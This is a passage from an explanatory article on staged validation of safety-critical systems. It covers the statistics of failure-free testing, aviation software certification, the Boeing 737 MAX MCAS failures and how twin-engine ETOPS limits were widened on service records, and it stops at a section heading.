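# Staged validation of safety-critical autonomous systems: what aviation and automotive safety standards offer AI agents

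## What staged validation is and why testing alone cannot prove safety

Staged validation, which some engineers call progressive validation, is a way of bringing a safety-critical system, one whose failure could kill or injure people, into use in steps. Developers gather evidence of safety at each step, and passing it permits wider or less supervised operation. For example, a new airliner flies with test pilots long before it carries passengers, and a driverless taxi first carries an employee who can take the wheel. Developers work this way partly out of caution and partly because the level of safety required of the most critical systems is too high for anyone to confirm by testing before the systems enter service.

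A hypothetical driverless shuttle bus between airport terminals can illustrate the basic terms. A hazard is a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident, such as low sun that blinds the shuttle's camera. Risk combines the severity of a hazard's effect with its likelihood, so a shuttle that scrapes a kerb every week may carry less risk than one that might hit a pedestrian once in ten years. Both definitions follow US aviation law, in eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* (2015). Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, for example that the shuttle brakes within 0.3 seconds of detecting an obstacle. Validation means checking that the specification and the finished system suit their real use, for example whether 0.3 seconds is soon enough when a child runs out from behind a luggage trolley.

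The operational design domain is the set of operating conditions that developers specify for a system. For the shuttle, that might be the terminal loop road, in daylight, below 25 km/h. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, such as carrying passengers round the loop with no attendant on board. An assurance level is a grade that reflects the severity of possible harm and sets how much development and checking work engineers must do, so the shuttle's brakes get a stricter grade than its passenger display. Aviation uses levels A (strictest) to E, while cars use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) from A to D (strictest). *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that, under the car standard ISO 26262, engineers determine the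 ASIL by rating each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation comes up) and controllability (how easily someone could avert the harm).

### Stages and gates

Work on the shuttle would normally start with hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and how severe it would be. They turn the list into requirements. In simulation, they can then try thousands of situations too rare or dangerous to stage with real people, although the results depend on how accurately the simulation represents the airport. Next, they test the real vehicle on a closed track in a controlled trial. In supervised service, the shuttle carries passengers with an attendant who can stop it, and in unsupervised service it runs without the attendant. Engineers monitor the shuttle for as long as it runs, and they may need to revise the hazard list based on what they find.

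A gate is the decision to let the system move from one stage to the next. Before reaching it, the people running the programme need to settle what evidence will count, who will judge it, what a pass permits, and what would withdraw that permission. For example, before removing the shuttle's attendant, the operator might require 3,000 hours of service without a dangerous failure. The airport's regulator would judge the record, because the project manager's deadline could bias the decision. A pass would only allow the shuttle to run empty on the same loop in daylight. The attendant would return after any collision.

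US rules published in the eCFR already require airlines and large aircraft makers to name the levels of management that may accept a risk, and to judge, before putting a safety measure in place, whether it will make the risk acceptable. If monitoring later reveals a new hazard or a measure that does not work, the company must assess the risk again. But each company defines its own process for deciding what risk is acceptable, and the hard part of any gate is still deciding how much evidence is enough.

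### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that dangerous failures arrive at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *t* hours is then e^(−rt). Now suppose that testers run the system for *t* hours and nothing goes wrong. They would like to say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below *r*. For that, a system with a rate of *r* or worse must have at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean run by luck:

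e^(−rt) ≤ 0.05, which gives t ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

So the testers need about 3/*r* hours without a failure. For a rate of one in 1,000 hours, that is 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous running, which is feasible. For a rate of one in a billion hours, it is 3 billion hours, which would take a single unit about 342,000 years and a thousand units running in parallel about 342 years.

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that they translate this into a probability of at most 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that at that rate, a single critical system,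 among the many on board, would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Self-driving cars face a milder version of the problem, with requirements in the hundreds of millions of miles.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the derivation assumes that test conditions match real use, that the system stays the same, and that failures are independent.

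If operating conditions differ from test conditions, the testers have measured the wrong failure rate. A shuttle's perfect summer record is little evidence that it can drive safely on ice. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use its reliability in one environment to calculate its reliability in the next. Some of the old evidence may still count. In a worked example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving vehicle has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new domain, which supports a confidence of 0.844 that it meets its safety target. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from its old domain raises that confidence only to about 0.899, where it levels off.

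If the system changes, the old hours describe a machine that no longer exists. This holds even for repairs. A repair can introduce a new fault worse than the one it removed, and the only way to rule that out by testing is another long clean run. (Approval after updates has a section of its own later.)

It is harder to notice when the independence assumption fails. Successive decisions by a vehicle often concern the same stretch of road and the same pedestrian, so a thousand correct decisions may amount to far fewer independent trials. Salako and Muhammad call the assumption approximate at best for this reason. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how, when an assessor doubts independence, more failure-free tests can lower their confidence past a certain point. This is probably because a very long run without failures could also mean that the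 tests are repeating each other. The effect disappears if the software is simple enough that it might contain no faults.

Poor records also weaken safety assessments. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor whose logs record each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that assessors who tried to use such logs cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

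### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

Two 1993 papers examined whether a cleverer method could avoid the enormous test times. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a requirement of at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one unit fail, and 114 years even if they tested 10,000 units at once. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has even odds of running another *t* hours without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation first.

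Extrapolating from debugging is not a practical way to show that software meets the target. The failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, but the bugs that cause the most failures show up first, leaving ever rarer ones behind. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in published data from a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. They assumed that the system takes ten inputs a second and, generously, that the trend holds all the way to the target. Programmers would then have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

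Redundancy works very well for hardware, but its calculated benefit for software depends on programs failing independently, an assumption Butler and Finelli reject. Suppose three teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. If each program is wrong on one input in a million, and the errors are independent, two will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli accept this calculation, but without independence, we can say only that the chance is between zero and about 1%.

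Testing also cannot establish that versions fail independently at the level that matters. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than independence would predict. A century of testing, about 877,000 hours, would have roughly a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers would then wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

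Experiments on less reliable software, where joint failures are common enough to count, contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard, so even teams that don't copy each other fail on the same ones. Diversity still improved reliability in such experiments, but by much less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest.

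A development method's perfect record is also too little evidence that the next project will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini apply a standard formula in which, starting from ignorance, *n* successes in *n* projects give an expected probability of (n+1)/(n+2) that the next one succeeds. Ten perfect projects give 11/12, or about 92%, which is far too low. Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence that a program matches its specification, but it covers only a formal description of the system and its surroundings. That description may leave out the cause of a crash, and better proof software does not correct the omission.

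Littlewood and Strigini did not claim a fixed numerical limit on the dependability that can be validated, although readers often thought they had. When they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt had shifted to whether the test set-up itself could be trusted.

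### What the industries rely on as well

Civil aviation regulators responded by requiring software developers to follow demanding practices instead of showing statistically that design faults are rare enough. Littlewood and Strigini summed up this position critically, writing that since nobody could prove the required probability, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Certification here means a regulator's formal finding that a design meets the safety rules.

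Design rules are probably the substitute's clearest strength. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required designers to assume that any single component might fail on any flight, however improbable, and to show that the aircraft could still fly and land safely. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) replaced that document but kept the no-single-failure requirement. An engineer can check such a rule by studying the design, without waiting 342,000 years for test results. Simplicity also makes a design easier to check, and Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argued that engineers should keep the number of interacting parts low enough to analyse. Britain's nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s went further and barred assessors from ever assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that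 needed more safety had to get it from separate protection.

Checks on the development process come next, and the assurance level determines how many are needed. For cars, ISO 26262 calls for written software safety requirements, tests of each software unit and tests of the units together, among other things. Careful work surely leaves fewer faults, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that the profession had collected little hard evidence in twenty years on how many fewer. Redundancy is also still useful. It protects well against hardware that wears out, because engineers can give each unit its own power supply and housing, but less well against a mistake that all the units share.

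All of this leaves some chance that an approved safety claim is wrong, and that chance accounts for most of the risk in early operation. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example in which assessors are 99% sure that a new system's probability of catastrophic failure is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight. If they are wrong, it could be as high as 10⁻³. The worst-case risk on the next flight is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the 10⁻⁹ bound. Proving a lower bound with the same 99% confidence would hardly reduce this risk, but accident-free operation does reduce it slowly.

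In their 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues justify staged release mathematically by replacing an unanswerable question, whether the system is safe enough for its whole life, with a smaller one, whether it will get through the next period without a mishap. If assessors start out 92% confident that a system has no dangerous design fault, then under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, any amount of mishap-free operation supports 95% confidence that about five times as much further operation will also be mishap-free. With a fixed fleet, two mishap-free months support that confidence for the next ten. If the fleet grows at a steady rate from nothing, one mishap-free year supports it for only about the next year and a half.

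The method assumes that the system and its use stay unchanged, and it requires that initial 92%, which Bishop and colleagues find plausible for a simple machine in a closed site such as a mine. They do not find it plausible for a consumer car that depends on machine learning, and they offer the method only for the car's early period of operation. One mishap also wipes out the accumulated confidence. They think this is reasonable early on, since a system with a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometres has probably missed that target if it has one in its first 100,000.

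## The Boeing 737 MAX: how aircraft systems are certified and what went wrong

No test programme can run long enough to confirm the level of safety that regulators require of an airliner, so certification depends on a chain of analyses and reviews. The Boeing 737 MAX went through that process and received its US certificate in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). In both accidents, a software function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

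The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), explains why Boeing added it. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings changed the airflow enough that the controls could feel lighter than US rules allow as the aircraft approached a stall, when the wings lose lift. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. It also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

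### The rule and its numbers

The main US rule on the safety of aircraft systems is 14 CFR 25.1309. Its current text (reproduced by the website CustomsMobile) sets limits for each "failure condition", a dangerous state caused by one or more failures or errors. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. A hazardous condition must be "extremely remote", and a major one "remote". The FAA's 2024 guidance gives approximate probabilities for these terms, and industry standards match each severity class to one of the assurance levels A to E.

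| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

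Boeing certified the MAX under an older version of the rule, which LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations* reproduces. That version had only two grades of failure condition: those that would prevent safe flight and landing, and those that would make the aircraft less capable or the crew less able to cope. The FAA's guidance banned catastrophic single failures, but that paragraph of the rule did not. Boeing's analysts also used the "hazardous" class, which was already recognised in the industry.

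The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, as the FAA recounts, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check this total proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

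10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since, reasoning that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. The values apply to hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as parts with a known failure rate, and the FAA does not treat them as targets for the accident rate. A good calculation does not justify a design if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The calculation also does not give the probability that engineers have misunderstood what a system should do.

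### Severity comes before design

Certification of a system starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers ask what would happen if each function stopped working, or if it activated when it should not. For example, MCAS might fail to act in a steep turn, or it might push the nose down in level flight. They give each case a severity class before they consider how to build the function. The class determines the probability limit and the assurance level. The FAA advises companies to do this assessment early, because everything later depends on it, and to update it as the design develops.

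In the preliminary system safety assessment, engineers check whether a proposed design could meet the limits. Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure). A function that relies on one such sensor would just meet the limit for a major condition but would exceed the limit for a hazardous one by a factor of 100. If the function acts only when two sensors agree, and they fail independently, the probability that both give false readings in the same hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. That meets even the limit for a catastrophic condition, provided no bird strike or maintenance mistake can disable both sensors at once.

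Once the design is detailed, engineers analyse it in two directions as part of the system safety assessment. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from each component and traces the consequences of its failure through the system. Fault tree analysis starts from a dangerous outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers also look for faults that can go unnoticed for many flights until a second failure makes them dangerous. In one FAA example, such a fault has a one in 1,000 chance of being present. The second failure can then occur at most about once in a million hours if both together are to occur no more than once in a billion hours.

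Two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body, describe these steps. ARP4754 covers how companies develop aircraft systems, including how they write requirements and check that the requirements are right. Boeing chose to follow its 2010 edition, ARP4754A, for the MAX. ARP4761 covers the safety analyses. The current editions, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, date from December 2023. ARP4761A adds methods for studying how one failure spreads through several systems.

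For a hazardous or catastrophic condition, engineers normally need a detailed quantitative safety analysis. For a major condition, which is less severe, they can often cite a similar system's good service record or argue from the design without calculations. If they rate a condition's severity too low at the start, they may therefore skip the analyses that would have exposed the mistake.

The safety analysis assigns failure rates to components but not to pilots, because the FAA does not think it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. If the crew can recognise a failure and responding would not overload them, the analysis may treat their response as certain to succeed.

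### Checking the software

Instead of a measured failure rate for software, the FAA accepts evidence that developers followed DO-178C (2011), a standard from the US aviation standards organisation RTCA. DO-178C lists 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for level B, 62 for level C, 26 for level D and none for level E. The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and version control.

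One of the main demands is traceability. Developers must be able to trace each system requirement to software requirements, code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. This exposes requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Another main demand is independence, which means that someone other than the author checks the work. It applies to 30 objectives at level A but only five at level C.

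Developers must also show how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the program evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

MCAS gives a convenient example. In simplified form, it acts if the pilot is flying manually *and* the flaps are up *and* the angle of attack is high. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

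| Test | Manual flight | Flaps up | High angle of attack | Should MCAS act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Each of tests 2 to 4 differs from test 1 in one condition, and the outcome changes each time. If a programmer types "or" in place of the second "and", the program will act in manual flight when the flaps are up or the angle of attack is high. Tests 1 and 2 satisfy level B because they produce both outcomes of the decision, but the faulty program passes both. It fails tests 3 and 4. The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

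None of these tests can establish whether the angle of attack is actually high. The program relies on a sensor reading, and even correct code will act on a false one.

FAA specialists, or company employees to whom the FAA has delegated the work, usually review a software project four times: when the plans are ready, during development, during testing and before final approval. They trace samples through the records. According to KNKT, the FAA accepted Boeing's master certification plan for the MAX in November 2013, authorised the official test flights in August 2016 and issued the aircraft's certificate in March 2017.

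The FAA later asked a panel from NASA and the aviation authorities of nine countries and the European Union to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel found, among other things, that the FAA received the hazard information on MCAS only when it authorised the test flights, much too late to influence the design (Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

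### How MCAS kept a low severity class

Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in late 2012, when the function could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Pilots in a motion simulator dealt with unwanted movements of that size, and Boeing classed the hazard in normal flight as major. But KNKT found that the engineers had moved the stabiliser without simulating the failure that would cause MCAS to move it. The pilots therefore did not face the distractions that a false angle-of-attack reading would also have caused: the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

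For steep turns outside the normal range of flight, Boeing classified the same hazard as "hazardous", with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. It then multiplied the probability that MCAS would fail by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in that range. This allowed MCAS itself to fail once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴). The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not standard practice and that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

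Because unwanted MCAS activation was classed as major, the ban on single failures, which covers only catastrophic conditions, did not stop Boeing from letting MCAS act on one sensor at a time, although the MAX carried two. Boeing also did not have to run a failure modes and effects analysis or draw a fault tree for unwanted activation. KNKT concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis could have revealed the dependence on one sensor.

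Boeing studied angle-of-attack failures across the whole aircraft, but its method hid the danger that MCAS added to a single false sensor reading. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's analysts considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor gives no reading and the other gives a false one. They had already classed that combination as catastrophic, and adding MCAS could not make the class any worse, so they did not redo the analysis. As a result, they did not reassess the simpler failure of one false sensor, which MCAS had made far more dangerous.

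In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Test flights had revealed poor behaviour near a stall at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low speed, about four times the original, and fell to 0.65 degrees at high speed. Boeing kept the hazard classification at major because it reasoned that high speed was still the critical case and little had changed there. It told investigators that pilots had tried the low-speed case in the simulator and rated it minor, but KNKT concluded that no simulation had let the stabiliser travel the full 2.5 degrees.

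Boeing's documented safety assessment was also out of date. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that it covered Revision C of the software requirements, which had only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel saw no documented safety analysis of MCAS for either later revision.

The larger limit also made Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react much more important. Boeing expected a crew to take one second to recognise a runaway stabiliser and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The original limit would have stopped the movement after 2.2 seconds (0.6 ÷ 0.27), whatever the pilot did. The new limit allowed it to continue for more than nine seconds, so a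 slow reaction could allow more than twice the movement Boeing had assumed.

The evidence for the four-second response time was poor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the three-second reaction time to decades-old guidance, from when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The FAA had written that guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and the panel found no studies that supported it. Experiments by the FAA and NASA had found much longer reaction times, even among working airline pilots. The US House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, disclosed that Boeing also had a warning of its own. A company test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and had considered the result catastrophic.

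MCAS could also act more than once. After a pilot moved the stabiliser back with the trim switches on the control column, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again if the sensor still indicated a high angle. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed this and judged repeated activation no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would fully correct each movement. The FAA's summary of its review of the redesigned aircraft lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues (FAA, 2021).

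I think the severity class was the decisive mistake.

A catastrophic classification would have ruled out relying on a single sensor, however reliable. The lower classification depended on pilots reacting quickly and correctly to MCAS, a function most had never heard of. Boeing had removed its description from the draft crew manual during certification.

### Two crashes and a risk estimate

The failure first appeared on a flight that landed safely. On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and KNKT could not establish that the engineer had tested it properly. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the stick shaker ran for about 96 minutes and the stabiliser kept moving by itself. The captain, with a third pilot also in the cockpit, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor.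 Boeing had counted on this response, but it came more than two minutes after the captain radioed that the flight had an urgent problem. The captain's report did not mention the stick shaker or the switches, so the next crew had no warning.

The following morning, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610. It hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes later, and all 189 people on board died, as ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. The 737 MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

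In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS, if left uncorrected, would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The House committee made this estimate public a year later. The certification standard is that no catastrophic condition should occur during the life of a fleet. The FAA judged that the new instructions would control the risk until the software was ready, so it again relied on pilots responding correctly.

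Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3, and MCAS commanded the nose down four times. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarised, the crew switched off the electric motor but then reported that the manual trim was not working. This left them no way to return the stabiliser to a safe position. The manual trim wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and further out of balance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce those forces.

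Other countries, starting with China, grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the control column.

The FAA had produced an alarming estimate three months before the second crash, but it had no fixed level of risk that would require it to ground the aircraft. Without one, a regulator has to weigh an uncertain danger against the immediate cost of grounding a fleet.

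### Did certified software cause a crash?

Engineers sometimes say that software certified under DO-178 has never caused a fatal airliner crash. The MCAS crashes are consistent with a narrow reading of that claim, because investigators did not find that the code departed from its requirements. The software responded to a high angle-of-attack reading by moving the stabiliser, as Boeing had specified.

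The claim is true only if "software error" means a difference between the code and its specification. The FAA's definition of an error also includes mistakes in requirements and design. By that definition, MCAS contained a serious error, although the software never "failed" in the sense of no longer working as intended. In the terms introduced earlier, the verification of MCAS succeeded but its validation did not.

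The narrow version of the claim, if true, is still good evidence that DO-178C's methods keep coding mistakes out of critical systems. But DO-178C starts from the system's safety requirements, so more coverage tests or another independent code review would probably have confirmed that MCAS worked as designed. Engineers had a chance to catch the mistake earlier, when they classified the hazard and chose the sensor, and again when they raised the limit.

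### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

US law lets the FAA delegate approval work to qualified people outside the agency. Since 2009, Boeing has been allowed to choose employees who check designs against the rules on the FAA's behalf. A 2011 government audit that KNKT cites found that such delegates made about 90% of the compliance decisions for one manufacturer's new aircraft.

For the MAX, the FAA at first delegated to Boeing the acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans. It later handed over more, including safety documents for MCAS that it had originally kept for itself. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, only 24 of them engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which reported these figures, also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the checking. These employees had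 to try to settle questions inside Boeing before they could take them to the FAA.

Critics see a conflict of interest. The House committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, and reported that Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about the ten-second simulator result but did not tell the agency. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to catch it.

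Defenders of delegation reply that most aviation authorities use it, because the people who best understand a new aircraft usually work for its manufacturer. They can also point out that in the years before the review, airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. An advisory committee to the US Transportation Secretary endorsed delegation in January 2020, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review held that the extent of delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged.

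The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks because it mostly reflects older, simpler aircraft. But the details of the MAX case favour the defenders' condition over an outright ban. FAA engineers could not have questioned the 2.5-degree limit because the documents they had did not mention it. Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several revised 737 documents and had not updated the certification plans to cover low speeds. Its engineers did not regard the function as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The panel believed that the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been properly involved. Proper involvement would have required Boeing to disclose the change and the FAA to have enough experienced people to see why it mattered.

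Approval by other countries added little protection. Indonesia's regulator sent a team to Boeing for ten days in April 2017. Boeing mentioned MCAS in a briefing. The team ran short of time and asked for more. It raised nine additional requirements, none of which concerned MCAS.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with those employees' work. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical or novel system before it delegates that system's approval.

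The rule on system safety took longer to change. An FAA advisory group had recommended revisions in 2010, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that the delay had let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance". The final rule was published in August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), seven years after the MAX received its certificate. In the accompanying guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all, and not to use pilot action as a substitute for sound design. Manufacturers may still count a reasonable response as successful, but must first verify that crews will recognise the problem and can be expected to act in time.

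## Twin-engine flights over oceans: permission widened on service record

Airlines can carry passengers in a new aircraft as soon as the FAA has certified it and approved their operation, but not on every route. Under US rules, a twin-engine airliner must stay within 60 minutes of a usable airport, flying on one engine, unless the FAA authorises more. Flights beyond that limit are called ETOPS, short for "extended operations". Since 1977 the FAA has raised the limit in steps, based mostly on how often engines stopped on ordinary flights.

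The danger is that one engine fails over the ocean and the other fails before the aircraft can land. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, traces the restriction on twin-engine flights to piston engines, which in 1952 failed about once in 4,000 hours. At that rate, a twin would lose both engines about once in 8 million flight hours. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would have one such double failure about every 16 years.

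### From 60 minutes to 180 and beyond

The first exceptions, in 1977, let twin-engine aircraft in the Caribbean fly up to 75 minutes from an airport. On 1 February 1985, a TWA Boeing 767 flew from Boston to Paris on a route with the same 75-minute limit. The more direct route saved 76 nautical miles. Eleven FAA representatives were on board to watch the engine readings.

Four months later the FAA published a general procedure for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), also called Advisory Circular 120-42. The FAA would normally assess a combination of aircraft and engine only after its world fleet had accumulated 250,000 engine-hours of service, with each hour flown by a twin counting as two. The airline needed 12 months of experience with the same combination. The FAA would not consider a longer limit until flights under this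 one had clearly justified it.

The 1985 procedure had no fixed limit on engine shutdowns. FAA specialists went through every significant failure and asked for a correction to each. In 1988, Advisory Circular 120-42A added shutdown rates and a 180-minute step. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes the resulting scheme:

| Longest diversion | Introduced | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, world fleet | Airline's experience |
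|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977 | No general figure | No minimum |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 (from 1988) | 12 months with this aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 2000 | 0.02 | Current 180-minute approval |

A fleet with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 could start at 120 minutes only if the manufacturer listed corrections that would bring the rate down to 0.02. After a year of service at 120 minutes, the combination could move up to 180.

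These rates are high enough to measure, unlike the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet should have about five in 250,000 engine-hours. Five is still a small sample, so if a fleet records exactly five, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.006 to 0.047. That is one good reason for the FAA to examine the cause of each shutdown as well as the count.

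Most of this evidence also came from flights on which an engine failure would do little harm. The count covers every flight by that type of aircraft, including short ones over land, where a crew that loses an engine usually has several airports within reach. Short flights are imperfect evidence about long ones, though, because water trapped in an engine, for example, might freeze only after hours at altitude.

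In 2007 the FAA turned the scheme into regulations and allowed diversion limits beyond 180 minutes for fleets with no more than 0.01 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. It reasoned that at this rate independent engine failures no longer limit how far a twin can safely fly. The limit then depends on whichever system runs out first, such as cargo fire suppression. European authorities preferred to tighten the maximum shutdown rate gradually, from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one. According to AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*, the Boeing 777 received a 330-minute limit in 2011 and the Airbus A350 a 370-minute limit in 2014.

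Engines became more reliable as the limits grew. Before 1985 the FAA thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 fleets had reached 0.01 or lower. Twins flew fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. DeSantis judged in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. That judgement excludes losses such as Air France flight 447, an ETOPS-approved twin that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a speed probe failed and the pilots made mistakes.

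### Approving the aircraft, the engine and the airline

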